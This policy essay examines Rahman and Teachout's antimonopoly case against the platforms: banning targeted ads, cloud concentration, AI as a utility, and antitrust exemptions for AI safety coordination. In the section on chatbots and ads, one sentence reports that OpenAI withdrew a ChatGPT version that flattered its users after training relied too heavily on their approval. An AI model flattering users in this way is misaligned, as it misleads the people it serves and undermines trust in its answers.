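Rahman and Teachout expect the platforms to replace targeted ads with modest fees. They divide Facebook's annual revenue at the time, just over $55 billion, by its roughly 2.2 billion users and get $25 per user a year.

This average combines regions where Facebook's revenue per user differs widely. Digiday reported that in the last quarter of 2018 alone, Facebook earned $34.86 from each user in the United States and Canada, compared with $7.38 worldwide. For the full year, the North American figure was about $112. With a flat fee of $25, Facebook would lose most of the money it made in rich countries, and many people in poor countries could not afford the fee.

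The sums are now much larger. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which brings the total for the last four quarters to $241.6 billion. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that 3.64 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day, so the company earns about $66 a year from each of them. The essay's 2.2 billion counted users in the same way, but it dated from late 2019, while the $55 billion was revenue for 2018. Using the 2019 revenue of $70.7 billion would have given about $32 per person.

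Meta no longer publishes revenue per user by region. In its annual report for 2025, it reported $78.9 billion in revenue from customers in the United States and Canada, or more than $200 per resident, including people who never use its apps. The per-resident figure is only a rough guide because the customers are advertisers, and some of their ads run in other countries.

Meta's ad-free subscriptions in Europe give some idea of how many people would pay. Meta began selling them for Facebook and Instagram in November 2023 at €9.99 a month on the web, and a year later cut the price to €5.99, or about €72 a year. It does not publish the number of subscribers, but the number cannot be large. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's apps earned $801 million worldwide from sources other than ads, 1.4 percent of their revenue, and more than half of that came from businesses paying to send messages on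 WhatsApp.

Low uptake of the subscription suggests that few people will pay €72 to avoid ads and tracking, so a platform that lost its targeted ads would probably stay free and sell general ones, which the proposed ban allows. Low uptake doesn't mean that people would abandon Facebook if they had to pay, because those who declined the subscription could keep using the site for free.

### Which harms come from targeting

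General ads also earn more when people stay longer, so a platform that sold them would still have a reason to hold attention. Such ads can reward sensationalism too. Rahman and Teachout trace the ad-funded press to the *New York Sun*, founded in 1833, which could not target its ads. In 1835 it boosted its sales with reports of bat-winged people living on the moon. The American Economic Liberties Project accepts that a ban on targeting would not stop overuse or keep platforms from favoring their own services. It wants the ban as an interim step toward a law that stops these networks from selling ads at all.

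Unstable rules have little to do with advertising. Teachout's own example in The Nation is Elon Musk, who bought Twitter and made users see more of his posts. He did this while many advertisers were leaving. Simons and Ghosh base their case for utility regulation on this kind of control over ranking, which they think is objectionable in a democracy even if a company uses it well. Personalization doesn't depend on ads either, since Netflix does it for paying subscribers.

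Targeted advertising is most strongly linked to surveillance. A platform without targeted ads would have much less reason to track people on other websites, though it would still have reason to record their clicks to rank their feeds.

Milli and colleagues (2025) tested the link between ranking and anger in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the ones those users would have seen in date order. Anger appeared in 62 percent of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 52 percent in date order. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, which fits the claim that engagement is a poor measure of what people want.

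It is less clear that this makes people more polarized. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. This changed how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties, although switching to the ranked feed did move people's opinions in a conservative direction.

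Ranking by engagement seems to promote anger, but its effect on polarization over a few weeks is small at most. These experiments can't rule out a larger effect over years. None of them changed how the platform made its money, so they don't show that a ban on targeted ads would reduce anger in the feed.

### Small advertisers and newspapers

The ban would also impose costs, some of them on the small businesses Teachout wants to protect. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt et al., 2025) compared ads that Meta delivered with and without data from other websites and apps, across more than 70,000 advertisers. Without the data, the typical cost of winning a new customer rose by about a third, and small advertisers lost the most. One of the researchers worked at Meta, but the experiment was large and randomized. The result probably overstates the cost of a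 ban, because ad prices would fall if every advertiser lost the data at once.

Newspapers sell targeted ads too. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) used a test in Google's Chrome browser and found that publishers' revenue fell by about 29 percent when advertisers couldn't track readers from site to site. A ban would probably reduce revenue by less, since advertisers in the test could move their money to readers they could still track. The effect on newspapers also depends heavily on whether the ban would cover ads that Google places on other companies' sites, because Google runs the leading software for selling them. The essay leaves this unclear. If the ban covered only ads on the platforms themselves, newspapers might win back some business, though many of Google's search ads would lose less because they depend mainly on what a person has just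 typed.

### Lakier's objections

Nearly two months after the essay appeared, Lakier (2020) argued in *The Limits of Antimonopoly Law*, another contribution to the Knight Institute's series, that neither breakups nor utility rules would do much for public debate. She wrote that breaking up the platforms would not directly change their rules on speech or privacy. It might give users more bargaining power, but they may not leave a network that all their friends use, and selling access to user data may be so profitable that every successor company does it. She added that a breakup would not save local news, because Facebook without WhatsApp would still attract far more advertising than the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*.

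Rahman and Teachout largely agree with her about breakups, which is why they also want the ban. On local news, Teachout later backed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let news organizations with fewer than 1,500 employees bargain collectively with the platforms. She cited an estimate that publishers with real bargaining power would get nearly $14 billion. Lakier had opposed a similar earlier plan because antitrust exemptions tend to favor big publishers, and she preferred direct subsidies. The size limit partly addresses her objection. But Teachout also grants that Craigslist had already taken newspapers' classified ads without targeting anyone, so not all of the lost revenue can be recovered.

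Lakier's other objection is constitutional. Utility rules usually require a company to serve everyone on equal terms, but Facebook and Google constantly decide which posts to remove, promote or bury. The Supreme Court has long held that the government usually cannot force owners who exercise such editorial control to carry speech they dislike. It made an exception for cable television in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, relying on evidence that the local cable company had a total monopoly in 99 percent of communities. By contrast, someone banned from Facebook can still post elsewhere. Lakier adds that a breakup would make equal-access rules even harder to defend, because each of the smaller companies would control less of what people see.

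The Court has since moved further in her direction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority treated selecting and ordering posts in a feed like Facebook's as expression protected by the First Amendment.

Rahman and Teachout cite the same cable case to support their position, because the Court accepted that the government has a strong interest in giving the public many sources of information. They also cite a 1945 decision in which the Court held that the First Amendment did not exempt the Associated Press from antitrust law. They admit that answering the constitutional critics will take more work. But their main proposal, a ban on targeted ads, is easier to defend than an equal-access rule because it would not tell a platform which posts to carry.

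Lakier thinks Congress can restrict what platforms do with personal data. The main obstacle is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records to drug marketers without the doctors' consent. She reads the decision narrowly, as a warning against laws that single out particular speakers. Even on this reading, a ban that applied only to advertising, and only to a few companies, could be struck down. A general privacy law would be more likely to survive a challenge, but it might leave the platforms' ad business mostly intact.

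### What the law now restricts

The European Union has gone further than the United States, though not as far as Teachout wants. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, forbids them to target ads using sensitive data such as religion, health or sexual orientation. It also forbids showing ads based on profiling to anyone the platform knows is a minor. Very large platforms must offer at least one way of ranking posts that does not rely on profiling. Targeting adults with other data is still legal if they consent.

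The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, for making users choose between paying for an ad-free service and accepting full tracking. Meta had by then added a free option with "less personalized" ads, and Li told investors in January 2026 that the company had agreed on further changes with the Commission. The ad option is the closest a major platform has come to testing Teachout's proposal, but users have to choose it, and Meta can still profile everyone else.

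Regulators have also begun to act against the harms directly. In July 2026 the Commission found that Facebook and Instagram broke the Digital Services Act through addictive features such as infinite scrolling and autoplaying videos, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The following month, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion in a settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, Veiga reports. Both cases concern how the apps hold people's attention, which a ban on targeted advertising would change only indirectly.

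The latest European case concerns scam ads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued on December 3, the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect users from millions of these ads, which people in the EU saw billions of times. If the finding is confirmed, Meta could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 figures.

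The American bill closest to Teachout's proposal is the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker introduced in January 2022. It would stop platforms and other ad companies from targeting ads with any personal data except a broad location, such as a city. They could still match an ad to the page it appears on. The bill would cover far more than essential infrastructure, which might help it survive a challenge based on *Sorrell*. Congress has not passed it. Some states have acted on their own. Maryland, for example, has banned targeted ads for people under 18 since October 2025.

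## How the argument was carried over to AI companies

The book, the submission to Congress and the essay with Rahman all came out before ChatGPT. Teachout has since applied their reasoning to AI, mainly by writing about the cloud, which is the computing power and storage that companies rent from the owners of large data centers. In *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* (2025), a column in The Nation, she writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the cloud and are using it to shut rivals out of AI.

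That share is slightly high. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, gives revenue shares of 29 percent for Amazon, 20 for Microsoft and 13 for Google, or 62 percent in total. Even so, a company that needs a lot of computing power has few other providers to choose from.

Teachout compares information technology to land. She writes that the flat, fertile ground along the Hudson River suited large estates worked by tenants, while Vermont's stony hills suited small farms and town meetings. She thinks who owns data centers will shape politics in a similar way, and that people miss this when they call technology a neutral tool.

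Her evidence comes from *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025), a report by the Open Markets Institute, the think tank on whose board she sits. She takes several complaints from it: the three companies hide their prices, charge customers different amounts for the same service, make it hard to switch providers, and use their other products, such as operating systems, to push customers toward their own clouds.

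The complaint about switching is partly about egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. Ramzanali thinks these fees make leaving artificially expensive. Foundation for American Innovation's *In Defense of Egress Fees* (2026) calls this "a mountain out of a molehill", because customers pay the fees for many routine transfers. It accepts, though, that the three largest providers charge several times what others do. In early 2024 all three dropped the fees for customers who leave altogether, so the fees now matter most to companies that want to use several clouds at once.

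The complaint about other products has stronger support. In July 2025, the UK's competition authority concluded that Microsoft's software licensing terms put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage in cloud computing. But the finding also shows that the three companies are rivals and that one can harm the other two.

The Open Markets Institute wants a dedicated regulator to audit cloud companies, run stress tests and make them serve everyone on equal terms. It also wants Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell their cloud businesses, and governments to buy more of their computing elsewhere. Teachout endorses equal access, public oversight and divestiture, along with price regulation. Divestiture would apply the idea behind her line-of-business rule to the cloud. An independent Amazon Web Services would have no AI models of its own to favor, but it would still be the largest cloud company, so she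 also wants it regulated.

She also warns that the collapse of one of the three could close hospitals and expose private data. The institute's example is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, but a security company's faulty update caused that outage, not a cloud provider. The Amazon outage of October 2025, which Ramzanali describes, is more relevant. It took down WhatsApp, Signal and Reddit and kept some people out of their bank accounts. Selling Amazon's cloud business to new owners would not have prevented it, because just as many customers would have depended on the same machines. Stress tests and easier switching between providers would probably help more.

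### Data centers, electricity and pay

In an April 2026 column for The Nation on natural gas, AI and electricity bills, Teachout argued that three "private taxes" were pushing the cost of power far above what ordinary people can afford.

Teachout's June 2026 article *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* presents the people now trying to block data centers as heirs of the Boston Tea Party. She describes the Tea Act of 1773 as a bailout, at the expense of American merchants, of the East India Company, which had 17 million pounds of unsold tea in London. The example suits her argument because the act would have made legal tea cheaper, so the colonists had little to complain about under a test based only on consumer prices.

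The comparison fits data centers less well. Residents often object to the noise, water use and effect on their power bills, and they might object just as much to a small company's data center. If residents made new data centers very hard to build, the companies that already own large ones could gain more power over AI developers.

Teachout's work on pay is closer to her argument about chicken farms. In "Algorithmic Personalized Wages", a 2023 article in the journal *Politics & Society*, she argues that employers who monitor their workers closely will be able to use software to set each worker's pay separately, and that the practice will spread from companies like Uber to ordinary jobs. A worker who cannot see anyone else's rate is much like a farmer whose contract forbids comparing pay with other farmers. But here the employer holds the power, regardless of who makes the software.

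Teachout seems to have written little about OpenAI or Anthropic themselves. Most of her later 2026 columns are about Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. and the midterm elections. Her next book, a citizen's guide to fighting monopoly, is due in January 2027. For now, anyone applying her 2020 argument to the AI labs has to work out most of the details themselves.

### How well the 2020 argument fits

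Her argument about services that businesses cannot avoid fits computing best. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, finds that their production is highly concentrated among firms such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them. But the largest AI labs, unlike a chicken farmer, have bargaining power. OpenAI completed a $122 billion fundraising round in spring 2026, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), and it buys computing from several suppliers. Small AI companies have much less bargaining power.

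The models themselves are easier to avoid. A business that is unhappy with ChatGPT can try Claude or Gemini, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own or rented computers. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders, but they are good enough for many jobs. Switching gets harder once a company has built its software and staff routines around one model.

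Conflicts of interest are common in AI. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of the company and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and has its own models. Both companies' positions closely resemble Amazon's position in its own marketplace, as Teachout described it in her submission.

AI labs can have the same conflict with their own customers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) points out that startups pay OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for access to models and then find these companies selling competing applications. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic blocked outside coding tools that had been posing as its own product, Claude Code, to get lower subscription prices. Anthropic had an ordinary business reason to stop this, but it also competes with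 those tools, so an outsider can't easily tell how much competition influenced the decision. Apple's removal of parental-control apps was hard to judge for the same reason.

Her argument about personal data fits some AI companies much better than others. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from subscriptions and businesses that pay for use, so they depend far less on advertising than Facebook does. That may be changing at OpenAI, which announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic promised to stay free of ads and mocked OpenAI's decision in a Super Bowl commercial, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026). Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target ads in most countries.

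The library in Teachout's essay with Rahman is a useful comparison for chatbots. A company that earned money from ads in its chatbot would have a reason to keep people talking, and it would learn far more about them than which pages they had read. A chatbot can also become too eager to please without ads. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, after training that relied too much on their approval.

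AI companies also spend heavily on politics, which fits Teachout's account of private power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start a super PAC in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. The companies are not acting as a single bloc, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors stronger regulation.

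### AI as a public utility

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has done more than Teachout to work out which parts of AI the state should regulate as utilities. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into layers, including chips, cloud, models and applications. They find several layers highly concentrated and favor setting rules in advance over waiting for lawsuits.

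Sitaraman (2026) explains in *AI as a Public Utility* that there has never been a strict test for what counts as a utility. Past American utilities included grain elevators as well as railroads. Utilities tend to be services that other activities depend on, and competition is usually limited, whether because one company can serve everyone most cheaply, because the service becomes more valuable as more people join, or because customers find it too hard to leave.

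The cloud is a strong candidate by this standard. Other businesses also build on AI models, but it is less clear that competition among them is limited. Sitaraman himself wrote in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched or beaten the American leaders with a fraction of their resources.

He stresses that utility law has many tools and that each industry needs its own set. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint published by Vanderbilt, proposes a milder one. Model companies could still set their own prices, but they could not discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, or between those customers and the companies' own products. Much would depend on which customers count as similar, since a startup with a hundred users costs more to serve per user than a bank with a huge contract.

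Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also says that intelligence will be a utility like electricity or water. He may mean only that people will buy it by the unit. But being called a utility can also appeal to a large company because governments have often protected utilities from competition in return for regulating their prices. Teachout wants to break up the cloud companies as well as regulate them, which would make that bargain less attractive to their owners.

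### The case for waiting

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Narechania and Sitaraman are wrong about models. A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a market more cheaply than two. AI seems to fit this definition because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so a company's average cost falls as it grows.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training has to be compared with the size of the market. They cite estimates that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. A market that large can cover several companies' training costs. They also cite research that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so followers can soon offer something nearly as good. They write that the railroads would not have been a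 very harmful monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

They also doubt that popular models will gain a lead by collecting more data from users. Companies now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on good problems than on having many users. Prices support their view that competition is fierce. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the better GPT-5, released in August 2025.

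Goldstein and Salib's comparison of costs is too generous, because a lab has to pay for years of research, failed experiments and a great deal of computing, not just one training run. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round suggests how much that can cost. For DeepSeek, Goldstein and Salib use the figure of just over $5 million for training its V3 model. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), which also opposes intervention, cites estimates of about $500 million for the company's total development and infrastructure.

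More surprisingly, Goldstein and Salib claim that some market power would be good for AI. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. As Goldstein and Salib describe this work, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they can never profit from a new idea. A few leading labs could earn high profits for several months before cheaper models caught up, and those profits would pay for the next advance. Regulators who set prices or quality could disrupt this process, since even experts are bad at predicting where AI is going. This is a good argument against price controls on models, but a much weaker one against a neutrality rule, which leaves prices and quality to the companies.

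It also barely addresses Teachout's column. Goldstein and Salib set aside the cloud and chips, though they agree that both look substantially more concentrated than models. They also leave out what happens when one company owns several layers, which is the central question in her case.

They also describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent as profit. In their view, the companies would have no market power, though they would still be immensely powerful. Teachout would probably see them as four private governments. In the book she defines a monopolist by its ability to set the terms for others, so low profits would not reassure her.

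Barnett does examine the ties between layers. He compares today's regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. One of his arguments, an old one from Bork's side of the antitrust debate, is that a company with a cloud monopoly can already charge AI developers the most they will pay, so it has nothing to gain by taking over their business too. If it does expand into AI, he argues, the likely reason is efficiency.

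Barnett accepts an exception where a company shuts out a rival in a neighboring market to protect its main business, as Microsoft did in the 1990s when the Netscape browser threatened Windows. That exception could easily apply to AI, because chatbots threaten Google's search engine and Google sells computing power to companies that make them.

Barnett's main evidence is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft committed about $13 billion, and OpenAI at first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 Microsoft's exclusivity was reduced to a right of first refusal, which ended in October. By then OpenAI had made deals with Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, and was selling ChatGPT to businesses for less than Microsoft charged for competing products. Barnett thinks that OpenAI might have remained an obscure startup without Microsoft's money, and that regulators who block such deals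 would leave AI to the tech giants.

He is right that Microsoft did not lock OpenAI up. But most of OpenAI's new suppliers are also large cloud companies, so it still depends on large companies, but on more of them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the leading labs will become independent competitors or go on relying on today's giants.

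Barnett also reports that ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the US chatbot market in December 2025. A court could treat a share that high as evidence of a monopoly if it lasted, but Barnett thinks the market is too young for shares to mean much.

Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, and Frazier think waiting is a mistake. They argue that regulators let the big social networks buy young rivals and are now being just as passive about AI. The FTC's failure to undo Facebook's purchase of Instagram gives their warning some support, because it shows how hard it is to reverse a merger years later. But regulators can review acquisitions early without treating AI as a utility.

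### An exemption for safety

Everyone discussed so far assumes that competition among AI companies is good, even if they disagree about how much there is. Some people who worry about dangerous AI think it is part of the problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that commercial pressure could lead labs to cut corners on safety. Labs could reduce the danger by testing models together and sharing what they learn, but fear of antitrust law may stop them.

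*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an Anthropic essay about AI that could design its own successor without human help. Anthropic says AI has not reached this point but is speeding up AI research alarmingly, and the company raises the possibility of a coordinated pause that the labs could verify. Coordination matters because a lab that stops alone loses customers and may hand the lead to a less careful rival, so all of them may keep going even if each would prefer to slow down.

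Competitors who agree to hold back new products look like a cartel, and good intentions are not a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. Sharing the results of safety tests is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release a model.

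AI companies face a real antitrust risk when they coordinate on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" that chatbot subscribers had sued over the companies' public support for slowing down. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill.

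AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption has drawn suspicion from both sides of politics. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust shield at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In the anti-monopoly movement, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", but it proposes a way to structure safety talks rather than rejecting them.

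A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still profit from a pause that preserves its lead. The details of an antitrust exemption therefore matter more than anyone's motives. An exemption that let labs share test results and security flaws would give them little chance to fix prices or block newcomers, while letting the leading companies decide privately how fast everyone may develop AI would be far riskier.

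There are also options short of an exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that the labs have more room under current law than the debate suggests. They can, for instance, ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, although a favorable answer would not stop customers from suing. Lawfare has published a proposal for limited legal protection modeled on an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighs clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies against relying on the law as it stands.

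Teachout does not appear to have taken a public position on the exemption. She has backed one that would let news publishers band together to bargain with Google and Facebook, but the publishers were the weaker side in those negotiations, while this exemption would go to some of the most powerful companies in the world. Congress could remove the need for an exemption by ordering a slowdown itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. That would also fit Teachout's view that people should press Congress rather than the companies.
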